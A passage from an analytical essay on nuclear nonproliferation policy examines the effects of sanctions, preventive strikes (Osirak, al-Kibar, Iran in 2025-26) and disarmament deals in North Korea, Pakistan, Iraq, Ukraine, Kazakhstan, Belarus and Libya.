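Enrichment gave North Korea a fallback if the United States did not deliver, and slow delivery protected the United States if North Korea was cheating. Each side then took the other's precaution as proof of bad faith. This explains the history better than cheating or late delivery alone, including why North Korea kept the plutonium freeze while it worked on uranium. But a government that had always intended to build the bomb might have acted the same way to collect the oil and gain time, and we cannot rule that out without North Korean records.

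The American response probably made things worse. In 2002 the enrichment programme was still some way from producing a bomb, while the stored fuel at Yongbyon already contained plutonium. Stopping the oil punished the violation, but it also gave North Korea an opportunity to end the part of the agreement that was working.

### From the summits to 2026

Trump met North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, three times in 2018 and 2019. At the first summit, in Singapore in June 2018, Kim promised to work towards "complete denuclearization" without saying what that meant or when it would happen. At the second, in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex in return for relief from the main UN sanctions adopted since 2016. North Korea had other enrichment sites, so Trump wanted more than Yongbyon and left without a deal. A short meeting at the Korean border in June led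 to one round of lower-level talks, which failed. The Americans feared losing their best leverage, the sanctions, in return for only part of the programme, and Kim would not give up the whole programme before he got relief from them. CBS News' *Trump says he expects to meet again with North Korea's Kim* (2026) reports that Trump gained nothing from the three meetings.

*Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea's Little Rocket Man* (Croucher, 2026) cites estimates by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, that North Korea now has about 60 warheads and material for at least 30 more. In June 2026 Kim Jong Un's sister, Kim Yo Jong, dismissed the American goal of disarming the country as an "anachronistic dream" (Hyung-jin Kim, 2026, *North Korea calls the US push for its denuclearization 'anachronistic dream'*). In November Kim Jong Un did not respond publicly when Trump offered to meet him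 during a visit to China. Days later he toured two factories for nuclear material and called the growth of his arsenal "an irreversible reality" (NPR, 2026, *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*). He has said he could return to talks if the United States drops its "hostile policy" and respects North Korea's status as a nuclear state.

Gong (2026) reported in *South Korea ditches 'denuclearization-first' strategy* that South Korea's government no longer puts the North's immediate disarmament first, though experts doubted that this would bring Pyongyang back to talks. The South Korean scholar Moon Chung-in wants talks to begin with suspending and reducing the North's arsenal and to leave its elimination for later. He told Bahk (2026), in *Denuclearization can no longer be on agenda for US-NK talks*, that North Korea would reject any call for talks on denuclearization. Kim might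 at least accept a limit on warheads in return for sanctions relief. But other governments would then see a state leave the NPT, build an arsenal and win sanctions relief while keeping much of the arsenal.

### Pakistan, and why the same sanction has different effects

Pakistan began its programme in 1972, after losing a war to India and losing the territory that became Bangladesh. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 gave Pakistan another reason to continue. The United States imposed sanctions in 1977 and 1978 and cut off most aid in 1979. Pakistan kept going, helped by centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

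After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help and offered it $3.2 billion in aid over six years. Pakistan had a nuclear weapon by about 1987. The United States cut off aid again in 1990, when Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and President George H. W. Bush would no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. In 1998 Pakistan responded to India's nuclear tests with its own, although President Clinton had offered aid to dissuade it and threatened further sanctions if it tested.

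In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) argues that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a running programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk. Pakistan depended on American aid and weapons, but for most of the 1980s its leaders had good reason to think they would get both despite their nuclear programme. Taiwan's leaders could not count on that, because the United States needed Taiwan less than it needed Pakistan.

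A state also depends less on the country threatening sanctions when others are willing to help it. China accounts for nearly all of North Korea's foreign trade and has often enforced sanctions loosely, so cutting the last American ties would change little. In the 1970s, South Korea had no alternative to the United States for its reactors or its defence.

The effect of sanctions also depends on whom they hurt inside the country. Solingen argues that exporters and banks that lose foreign business press their government to give way. North Korea has no independent exporters or banks, and Kim can shift the hardship onto people who cannot vote him out. Sanctions hurt business owners in Pakistan, but the army controlled nuclear policy and the bomb was popular.

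Finally, two governments facing the same financial loss can decide differently because they value the bomb differently. Argentina and Brazil had no enemy that a bomb would have deterred. Pakistan bordered India, a larger enemy that had already defeated it and was working on nuclear weapons of its own. To change Pakistan's decision, a penalty would have had to be very large, and Pakistan would have had to believe it would last. Days after the September 11 attacks in 2001, the United States again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and lifted the sanctions it had imposed for the nuclear tests.

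## Does a military attack end a weapons programme or revive it?

Neither sanctions nor aid stopped Pakistan's nuclear programme, and in the 1980s India considered bombing it. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Indira Gandhi approved plans for a raid on the Pakistani enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. Preventive attacks appeal to governments partly because they seem to work even against a state that would never agree to give up its programme.

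An attack destroys buildings and machines, but engineers keep what they know unless it kills them too. It can frighten a government into giving up the programme, or convince it that it needs a deterrent. It can also end inspections, which leaves outsiders knowing less about what the government does next.

The earlier inequality, pB − C − sL > H, helps show how these effects combine. In its first example, continuing was worth 25 and the alternative 20. Suppose an attack cuts the chance of success, p, from 0.5 to 0.3 and raises the remaining cost, C, from 15 to 20. Continuing is now worth 0, so the government stops. It still stops if the attack also makes a bomb 50% more valuable to it, because continuing is then worth only 15. At that higher value, the government resumes if it expects further attacks whether or not it builds, because the alternative falls to 10. It also resumes if its engineers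 bring p back up to 0.4, which makes continuing worth 30.

### Iraq and the Osirak reactor

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, usually called Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly described the purchase as "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli jets destroyed the reactor before it started operating.

Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have produced ranged from 1 kilogram a year (the CIA) to 8 (Israel). Iraq would therefore have needed one to eight years to produce 8 kilograms, the IAEA's figure for a first weapon. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that it could have done this unnoticed. French technicians worked at the site all the time, and diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive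 rods. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could withhold. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was less confident in the inspections. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for some months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid, by saying that the building was unsafe.

Saddam reacted to the Israeli raid by recalling the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and telling him to build a bomb in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while it worked on the bomb elsewhere.

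*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on several new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack on the Osirak reactor triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Braut-Hegghammer's summary for policymakers, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Belfer Center), adds that Iraq wanted Osirak to gain skills it could later use on a better reactor without inspectors.

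Other evidence suggests that Iraq was already trying to build a bomb before the raid. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to do so in December 1979, but the source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom Saddam's son-in-law called a "professional liar". Jo and Gartzke date the programme to 1973. Saddam probably wanted a bomb before 1981 but did not organise a serious effort to build one until the raid prompted him to.

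Defenders of the raid on Osirak argue that it delayed an Iraqi bomb. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, and Jeremy Tamsett considers this the main reason it had no bomb by 1991. Former American official Kenneth Pollack argues that even a limited delay was enough, because the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's chances for good. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was the harder and slower route. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists had not solved warhead design by 1991 either, so Iraq would have had no bomb by then even with Osirak intact.

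Pollack's argument also depends on a war that Israel could not have foreseen in 1981. If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990, Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995, by one former inspector's estimate, and nobody would have been inspecting the plants. But we can't attribute all of the programme's growth to the raid, because Iraq was fighting Iran from 1980 to 1988 and had other reasons to want a bomb. The raid seems to have removed a slow and fairly visible route to the bomb and encouraged Iraq to take a hidden one.

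### Sixteen attacks

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks caused shorter delays, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, but set production back by only a few months. In 1991 American bombers missed some Iraqi plants because the United States did not know they existed.

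The evidence on peacetime attacks is thin. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two since 1941, both by Israel, on Iraq and Syria. The record probably also overstates how effective attacks would usually be, because governments tend to avoid the hardest targets. The United States considered bombing China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but decided against it both times, partly because of the likely military consequences.

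Kreps and Fuhrmann also point out that attacks have delayed programmes most when the target was still far from a bomb, but that this is also when international law gives the attacker the weakest justification.

### Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. The reactor had not yet started up. Syria denied that it was a reactor and bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Few governments condemned the raid, and Syria is not known to have tried to build another reactor.

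Al-Kibar was a much better target than most. Syria had put its effort into one site and depended on foreign engineers, so it could not easily rebuild after losing both. The Belfer Center brief suggests that attacks are most likely to discourage states with little nuclear infrastructure, and may have the opposite effect on states that can produce fissile material themselves. Syria was in the first group, but the civil war that broke out in 2011 left its government only a few years in which it might have started again, and its restraint after that is weak evidence of the raid's effect.

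In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps warned that Iran had spread its nuclear facilities over many sites, might have undiscovered ones, and had the expertise to rebuild. They also thought an attack was less likely than many people assumed, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. That had changed by 2025, because the two countries had exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024.

### Iran from the 2003 halt to the 2015 deal

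Iran began secret work on nuclear weapons in the late 1980s and later organised it into a project called the Amad Plan. In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran halted the Amad Plan in late 2003, though some weapons-related research continued until 2009.

American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme mainly because of international pressure. Fear of attack probably contributed, because the United States had overthrown the government of neighbouring Iraq shortly before the halt. But Iran's leaders could still expect to avoid an attack by stopping, and they gave up little, since they kept the scientists and continued to develop enrichment.

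In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The table compares the main limits with what Iran was doing just before the attacks of June 2025.

| | Limit under the 2015 deal | Planned duration | Iran by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years | Up to 60 percent |
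| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas | 15 years | 440.9 kg at up to 60 percent, and much more at lower levels |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060, all at Natanz | 10 years | Many thousands more, at several plants |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment | 15 years | Enriching to 60 percent |

The permitted stock contained about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for one weapon. American officials estimated that under the deal Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months before it. Iran also agreed to redesign a reactor that could have produced plutonium and to give inspectors wider access.

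Critics of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal objected that its main limits would expire, that Iran could keep enriching uranium, and that it did not cover missiles. Supporters replied that the deal would hold back Iran's programme for more than a decade and let international inspectors monitor it in the meantime.

### From the American exit to war

President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran stayed within them for another year and then began to exceed them step by step.

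Two of Iran's biggest steps in enrichment followed attacks that it blamed on Israel. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the Amad Plan. Parliament then passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent, which Iran began in January 2021. In April 2021 sabotage cut the power at Natanz, and within days Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 percent. Iran may also have meant these steps as leverage, since a new American president, Joe Biden, wanted to revive the nuclear deal. The talks to revive it failed.

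Iran was enriching uranium far beyond civilian needs, but American intelligence agencies did not think it was building a bomb. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003, as *US Intelligence Says Iran Is ‘Not Building a Nuclear Weapon’* reports.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists as well as senior commanders. On 22 June the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants in 12 days. Iran then suspended cooperation with the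 IAEA, and the UN restored sanctions on Iran in September.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Ali Khamenei. Trump cited an "imminent threat", but less than three weeks later Gabbard told the Senate in written testimony that Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment capability since June 2025. She left this out of her spoken testimony, according to Arab News' *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds*. Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026) quotes her written statement that the entrances to the bombed underground sites were "buried and shuttered with cement".

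A ceasefire began on 8 April. Iran then reaffirmed in a memorandum with the United States that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons. Each side accused the other of violations, and fighting resumed on 8 July. By November a new full-scale attack seemed less likely for the time being, but the conflict had not ended.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency cannot establish how much of it remains, in what form, or where, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The original stockpile would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten weapons. Iran would still have to enrich it further, but a small hidden plant could do this because most of the enrichment work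 is already done.

Inspectors have not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. They have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan, and in November the IAEA wrote in a confidential report that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether the plant held nuclear material (quoted in Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

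Iran is still a member of the NPT, but in September lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board (Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). On 23 November the head of the national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, said that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leadership decided to withdraw (Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars*, 2026).

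The new supreme leader is Khamenei's son Mojtaba. American intelligence agencies believe he is far more interested in nuclear weapons than his father was and wants a warhead small enough for a long-range missile, according to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report from July. But he has never publicly called for nuclear weapons, and the United States has not publicly concluded that he has ordered Iran to build them.

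### Does Iran want a bomb more, or is it less able to build one?

One view is that the attacks gave Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb. For two decades it stayed close to building one without doing so, perhaps hoping that the capability alone would deter its enemies, but they attacked anyway. In a related argument, *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, links the attacks on nuclear sites to calls to reconsider membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including some from the Assembly of Experts, which chooses the supreme leader.

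Calls to leave the treaty are weak evidence of a decision, because threatening to leave is also a way to bargain. The intelligence about Mojtaba Khamenei is stronger evidence, but much of it dates from before the 2026 war, so the war cannot have given him the views it describes. The war did help bring him to power by killing his father, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. An attack can therefore make a government more interested in a bomb by changing who leads it, even if no one's views change.

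The opposing view is that Iran's ability to build a bomb matters more than its desire for one. It has lost its main enrichment plants and many of its leading weapons scientists. Israel and the United States have repeatedly found its people and facilities, and can strike again from the air if it rebuilds. Iran might want a bomb more than ever and still judge that it could never finish one. The missile warhead that Mojtaba Khamenei reportedly prefers would also take longer to develop than a crude device.

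This view is convincing for the large plants but less so for the uranium. If most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent is still in blocked tunnels, Iran would have to dig it out, probably under satellite surveillance. If Iran moved some of it before the strikes, the attackers destroyed the plants after much of the slow work of enrichment was done. Iran has also moved centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Ynet.

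On the current evidence, the attacks have probably delayed an Iranian bomb and made Iran's leaders more likely to want one. How long the delay lasts depends on whether the United States and Israel keep finding new facilities and are willing to keep bombing them. The 2015 deal limited Iran to a small stock of enriched uranium that inspectors could weigh, whereas the strikes left enough for about ten bombs unaccounted for. However, that deal was no longer on offer in June 2025, and a new one would have had to cover a much more advanced programme. American analysts did not expect further bombing to make Iran easier to negotiate with, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

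### What would tell the two apart?

Iran's refusal to admit inspectors fits both views. It could be hiding weapons work or how little it has left. It may also fear that inspectors' reports would help its enemies choose targets, or it may want to trade access for sanctions relief.

Work on the warhead, such as casting uranium metal or testing the explosives that compress a core, would be better evidence of a decision to build. Reopening the tunnels would be more ambiguous, since Iran might only want to move the uranium somewhere safer. An order to build that cited the attacks as the reason would be the strongest evidence that they had strengthened Iran's intent, but outsiders might not see such an order for decades.

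The most useful test may be what Iran does if the threat of attack fades. If the bombing took away only its ability to build a bomb, Iran would probably rebuild enrichment and resume weapons work once that looked safe. If Iran has concluded that a bomb is not worth the danger, it should hold back even after it could rebuild. If inspectors returned under an agreement and found nearly all of the 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium untouched, that would suggest Iran had mainly been using uncertainty about the stockpile to bargain.

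Iraq kept its programme hidden for ten years after the Osirak raid, so until inspectors return to Iran, a lack of visible activity there is weak evidence that work has stopped.

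## What happened to states that gave up weapons or programmes, and did others learn from it?

Iran's leaders can also look at the often-cited cases of Ukraine and Libya. Ukraine handed over the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Högklint (2025) argues in *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance* that the present system rewards states that build nuclear weapons and endangers those that give them up. It is much harder to establish whether these cases have changed any government's decision.

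### The weapons on Ukraine's soil

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left about 29,000 nuclear weapons in four new states. Russia had more than two-thirds of them. The table shows the long-range weapons in the other three. Its figures come mostly from Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*.

| | Ukraine | Kazakhstan | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | 176 | 104 | 81 |
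| Warheads on those missiles | 1,240 | 1,040 | 81 |
| Long-range bombers | 44 | 40 | – |
| Nuclear cruise missiles for the bombers | about 600 | 370 | – |
| Parliament voted to join the NPT | November 1994 | December 1993 | February 1993 |
| Last warheads left | May 1996 | April 1995 | November 1996 |

Ukraine also had about 2,600 tactical weapons, which are shorter-range and meant for the battlefield. Altogether it had the third-largest arsenal in the world.

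Ukraine could not launch the Soviet nuclear missiles left on its territory. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and the marshal who commanded the joint forces of the former Soviet republics had the authority to launch them, and underground cables connected the missile bases to Moscow. Ukraine gradually took over guarding and administering the weapons, and many of the troops swore loyalty to it. It also wanted a "blocking button" to veto a launch. In April 1992 the head of a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems told the government that Ukraine could not add one without Russia's consent.

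The tactical weapons were easier to use than the long-range ones because, as *A theory of nuclear disarmament* points out, they did not need launch codes. But Ukraine had sent them all to Russia by June 1992, before its parliament had seriously debated keeping any nuclear weapons. The paper argues that Ukraine could have broken the codes for the long-range weapons in time.

### What would independent control have taken?

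Ukraine would have had to replace the launch controls and retarget the missiles, which were aimed at the United States. It would then have had to maintain the warheads, which depended on Russian servicing, and eventually make new ones.

It had some of the means. A factory in Dnipro had built the 46 newest missiles, and Ukraine had uranium mines and many experienced engineers. What it lacked was a way to make fissile material. A 1993 study by Ukrainian scientists estimated that building centrifuges and enriching uranium would take five to seven years, according to War on the Rocks' *Denuclearization Again?*

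The financial cost of keeping the arsenal is hard to estimate because it would have depended on how much Russia helped and how many foreign loans Ukraine lost. General Volodymyr Tolubko, a member of parliament who had commanded a missile division, argued that nuclear weapons would be cheaper than modernising a large army. But he admitted that Ukraine could keep them working only in partnership with Russia. Volodymyr Horbulin, later the president's national security adviser, recalled that Ukraine had neither the time nor the resources to turn the arsenal into its own deterrent. The country had hyperinflation and needed help from the International Monetary Fund, in which the United States had the most influence.

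### The debate in Kyiv

Ukraine's 1990 declaration against nuclear weapons owed much to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, but its drafters also had a strategic reason. They thought Ukraine could not leave the Soviet Union while it was part of a nuclear force run from Moscow. "By being a nuclear power we could not attain full independence," said Volodymyr Vasylenko, one of the drafters. The attempted coup of August 1991 showed that the danger was real. Blair (1993) recounts in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* that the plotters sent the commander of Soviet ground forces to Kyiv to threaten an invasion if Ukraine did not obey.

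After independence, some of the same nationalists objected to giving the weapons to Russia, the country they feared most. In early 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk stopped sending tactical weapons there, saying he had no proof that Russia was destroying them. He resumed the transfers in April, after Yeltsin agreed to checks.

Kravchuk opposed nuclear weapons but maintained that Ukraine owned those on its territory and deserved compensation. Yuri Kostenko, the environment minister, wanted to keep some until Ukraine found another way to protect itself. In February 1993 the foreign ministry reviewed Ukraine's options and advised giving the weapons up, because keeping them would bring doubtful benefits and put Ukraine in violation of the nonproliferation regime. In June Leonid Kuchma, then prime minister, still argued for keeping the 46 missiles built in Dnipro. Tolubko, one of the few who openly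 called for a nuclear deterrent, proposed one in July that would deter the United States. The ministry replied that Russia would help to run it only if Ukraine entered a close political and military union, which most Ukrainian leaders wanted to avoid.

Sinovets and Budjeryn argue that American leaders misread this debate because they assumed Ukraine wanted a deterrent against Russia. Budjeryn finds no sign that Kostenko or Kuchma thought of the weapons in military terms. This may be too simple, since a politician who wants to keep missiles until his country is safe presumably thinks they make it safer in the meantime.

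Ukraine behaved mostly like a government bargaining over terms. In November 1993 its parliament approved an arms reduction treaty with the United States but rejected a clause that would have obliged Ukraine to join the NPT, asking for compensation and security guarantees first. In January 1994 a deal was signed under which Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would cover the cost. Kuchma became president in July and asked for the security promises in a separate document, which helped him win the parliamentary vote on joining the NPT that November.

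### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

Kuchma signed the *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession to the Treaty* (1994) in Budapest on 5 December 1994, with the leaders of Russia, Britain and the United States. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Budapest Memorandum* summarises what the three powers promised:

- to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders
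- not to use force, economic coercion or nuclear weapons against it
- to go to the United Nations if it became a victim of aggression
- to consult if questions arose about these commitments

The promise to go to the UN refers to aggression involving nuclear weapons, and the promise not to use force has an exception for self-defence. Nobody promised to fight for Ukraine. Its diplomats had asked for a guarantee, but by the end of 1992 it was clear that the United States would offer little beyond what it had already promised other countries. The English text has "assurances" where the Ukrainian and Russian texts have a word that means "guarantees", and all three versions are authentic. But Ukraine's leaders knew how weak the promises were. Parliament stated in the law joining the NPT that it would treat the use of force by a nuclear state against Ukraine's territory as grounds for withdrawal.

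Russian troops seized Crimea in early 2014, and Russia annexed it that March. Russia also sent forces into the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. Ukraine called for consultations under the memorandum, but Russian officials refused to attend. Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, noted at the time that the memorandum was a political document with no means of enforcement. On 24 February 2022 Russia began a full-scale invasion.

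Russia plainly broke the promises it made in the Budapest Memorandum. The United States and Britain arguably kept theirs, since they had promised only to respect Ukraine's borders, consult and go to the UN. That is little comfort in Ukraine, where the Kyiv Independent's *30 years ago today, Ukraine traded nuclear arms for security assurances* (2024) called the memorandum "a decision that still haunts Kyiv today".

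### Should Ukraine have kept them?

In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer (1993) argued that Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons. He reasoned that Russia was about three times as powerful as Ukraine, that the two had serious disputes over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet, and that no Western country would make a meaningful promise to defend Ukraine. He concluded that only nuclear weapons could reliably deter a Russian attack. He also thought Ukraine was likely to keep its weapons whatever anyone else did, so the United States might as well help it do so safely.

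Mearsheimer addressed four objections:

- *Other states would copy Ukraine.* He replied that insecurity drives proliferation, and that a Russian conquest of Ukraine would alarm Poland and Germany far more than a Ukrainian bomb would.
- *Ukraine could not run a safe and secure arsenal.* He calculated that if a surprise attack destroyed all its bombers and 90 percent of its missiles, 18 missiles with 128 warheads would remain. If only 13 of those warheads reached Russian cities, Russia would be devastated.
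- *Russia might attack before the arsenal was ready.* He thought that Russia would be too afraid that a few of the weapons already worked.
- *Deterrence might fail.* He accepted this risk as the price of making a conventional war less likely.

Steven Miller replied in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* with *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*. He conceded that the hopes for peace and for Ukraine's safety were not "trivial or easily dismissable" and seemed convincing at first glance, but he rejected the conclusion.

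Mearsheimer's forecast of Russian behaviour and his doubt about Western guarantees both look very good today, but his forecast of Ukrainian behaviour proved wrong within eighteen months. He also expected Russia to defeat Ukraine's army in a conventional war, but in 2022 that army stopped the Russian advance on Kyiv.

His case is weakest for the period before Ukraine had working weapons. His calculation of surviving warheads assumes that Ukraine could launch them. He acknowledged that it supposedly could not, though he saw signs that Ukraine might control the bombers and was developing its own command system. Russian officers ran the existing system, so they would have had a fairly good idea of what Ukraine could fire. Debs and Monteiro's theory predicts that a weak state in this position, without a protector, will not be able to finish a bomb.

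AFSA's *Should Ukraine Have Kept Nuclear Weapons?* reports that Kuchma told the BBC after leaving office that Ukraine could not "respond adequately to Russia" without nuclear weapons. The Lugar Center's *The Role of Nuclear Weapons During the Crisis in Ukraine*, by contrast, concludes that Ukraine benefits significantly from its decisions of the 1990s. They could both be right. A finished Ukrainian arsenal might well have prevented the 2022 invasion, but in 1993 Ukraine could only have tried to build one, with no money and against the wishes of both Russia and the United States. The invasions show that an arsenal's value (B in the earlier inequality) was higher than many people thought, but not that Ukraine was likely to succeed in building one or could have withstood the punishment for trying.

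### Kazakhstan and Belarus

Kazakhstan bargained too, but for a shorter time. In early 1992 its president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, claimed that it was a "temporary" nuclear state. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a device before 1967, and the Soviet Union had been testing bombs in Kazakhstan since 1949. The American secretary of state, James Baker, told him that the treaty had no category for temporary nuclear states. Nazarbayev asked the United States to promise immediate help if anyone attacked or threatened Kazakhstan, but got only the standard assurances for NPT members.

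He gave in that May, just after Kazakhstan had signed a collective defence treaty with Russia and while the American company Chevron was negotiating to invest in a huge Kazakh oil field. Kazakhstan later let the United States secretly remove about 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from one of its factories.

Belarus hardly bargained. By some estimates, about 70 percent of the fallout from Chernobyl had landed there, and its leaders regarded the weapons as a burden that belonged to Russia. "We have nothing to do with these weapons," the speaker of parliament, Stanislav Shushkevich, told its members before they voted to join the NPT. A new president, Alexander Lukashenko, suspended the removal of the last 18 missiles in July 1995 because he expected Belarus and Russia to unite. Russia persuaded him to let them go. In 2023 Russia announced that it was again stationing tactical nuclear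 weapons in Belarus, under Russian control.

Kazakhstan and Belarus received security assurances much like Ukraine's, and Russia has invaded neither. All three gave up the same kind of weapons at about the same time, so disarmament alone cannot explain why Russia attacked only Ukraine. The most obvious difference is that Kazakhstan and Belarus stayed in military alliances with Russia, while Ukraine moved towards the West. Russia also fought a war in 2008 against Georgia, which had never claimed any Soviet nuclear weapons. But a disarmed country that can stay safe only by remaining Russia's ally has given up much of its independence.

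### How far had Libya got?

Libya joined the NPT in 1975 but tried for decades to get a bomb. It first looked for one to buy, and in the 1990s it turned to the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which sold it centrifuges, parts for thousands more and a warhead design. But Libya never had a working enrichment plant. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in December 2003 that the programme was "in the very initial stages of development". His gut feeling was that Libya was three to seven years away from a weapon.

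Gaddafi had been looking for a way out of isolation for some time. The United Nations had imposed sanctions on Libya over the 1988 bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, and the United States had its own. According to Martin Indyk, who took part in secret talks for the Clinton administration, Libya offered in 1999 to give up its unconventional weapons programmes. The Americans wanted to settle the Lockerbie case first.

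In March 2003, days before the American invasion of Iraq, Gaddafi's envoys approached Britain and the United States again. That October the Americans and their partners intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libyan officials then showed British and American experts around previously secret sites, and on 19 December Gaddafi announced that he was ending the programme. In January 2004 American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents to Tennessee.

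### Why did Gaddafi stop?

Members of the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to disarm. Gaddafi's former foreign minister, Abdel Rahman Shalgham, gave some support to the idea that threats mattered. He said that in 2001 Bush sent Gaddafi a message telling him to get rid of his weapons or see the United States destroy them. The timing of Libya's approach in March 2003 also fits, since American troops were massed in Kuwait.

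The 1999 offer is strong evidence against treating the invasion as the main cause. If Indyk is right, Gaddafi was willing to trade the programme four years earlier, when there was no prospect of an American attack. Sanctions explain that offer better. They blocked investment in Libya's oil industry. The UN suspended its sanctions in 1999 after Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects, which showed Gaddafi that concessions worked.

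Libya's programme was in such a poor state that Gaddafi lost little by giving it up. When the chance of success is low, even a modest reward can outweigh a programme's remaining value. But the programme had been going badly for decades, so its poor state alone cannot explain the timing. The most likely explanation is that Gaddafi had wanted to trade away the failing programme since the 1990s, and that the war made him hurry and the captured ship made it much harder to hide anything. Högklint considers it unclear whether the war prompted the decision or Gaddafi was completing something he had already begun.

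### What Libya got, and the war of 2011

The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. Libya also won a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, but Gaddafi wanted more. His son Saif al-Islam said the United States had offered security guarantees, but no treaty ever committed it to defend Libya or its government. By 2005 Libyan officials were complaining that they felt cheated and humiliated, partly because Americans described the decision as a surrender. In 2009 Gaddafi held up a shipment of enriched uranium he had promised to send abroad.

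In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces attacked them. In March the UN Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians, and NATO's air campaign continued until rebels killed Gaddafi in October. During the war his son Saif al-Islam called Libya's experience "a good lesson for anybody", meaning that a government should stay strong and never trust NATO.

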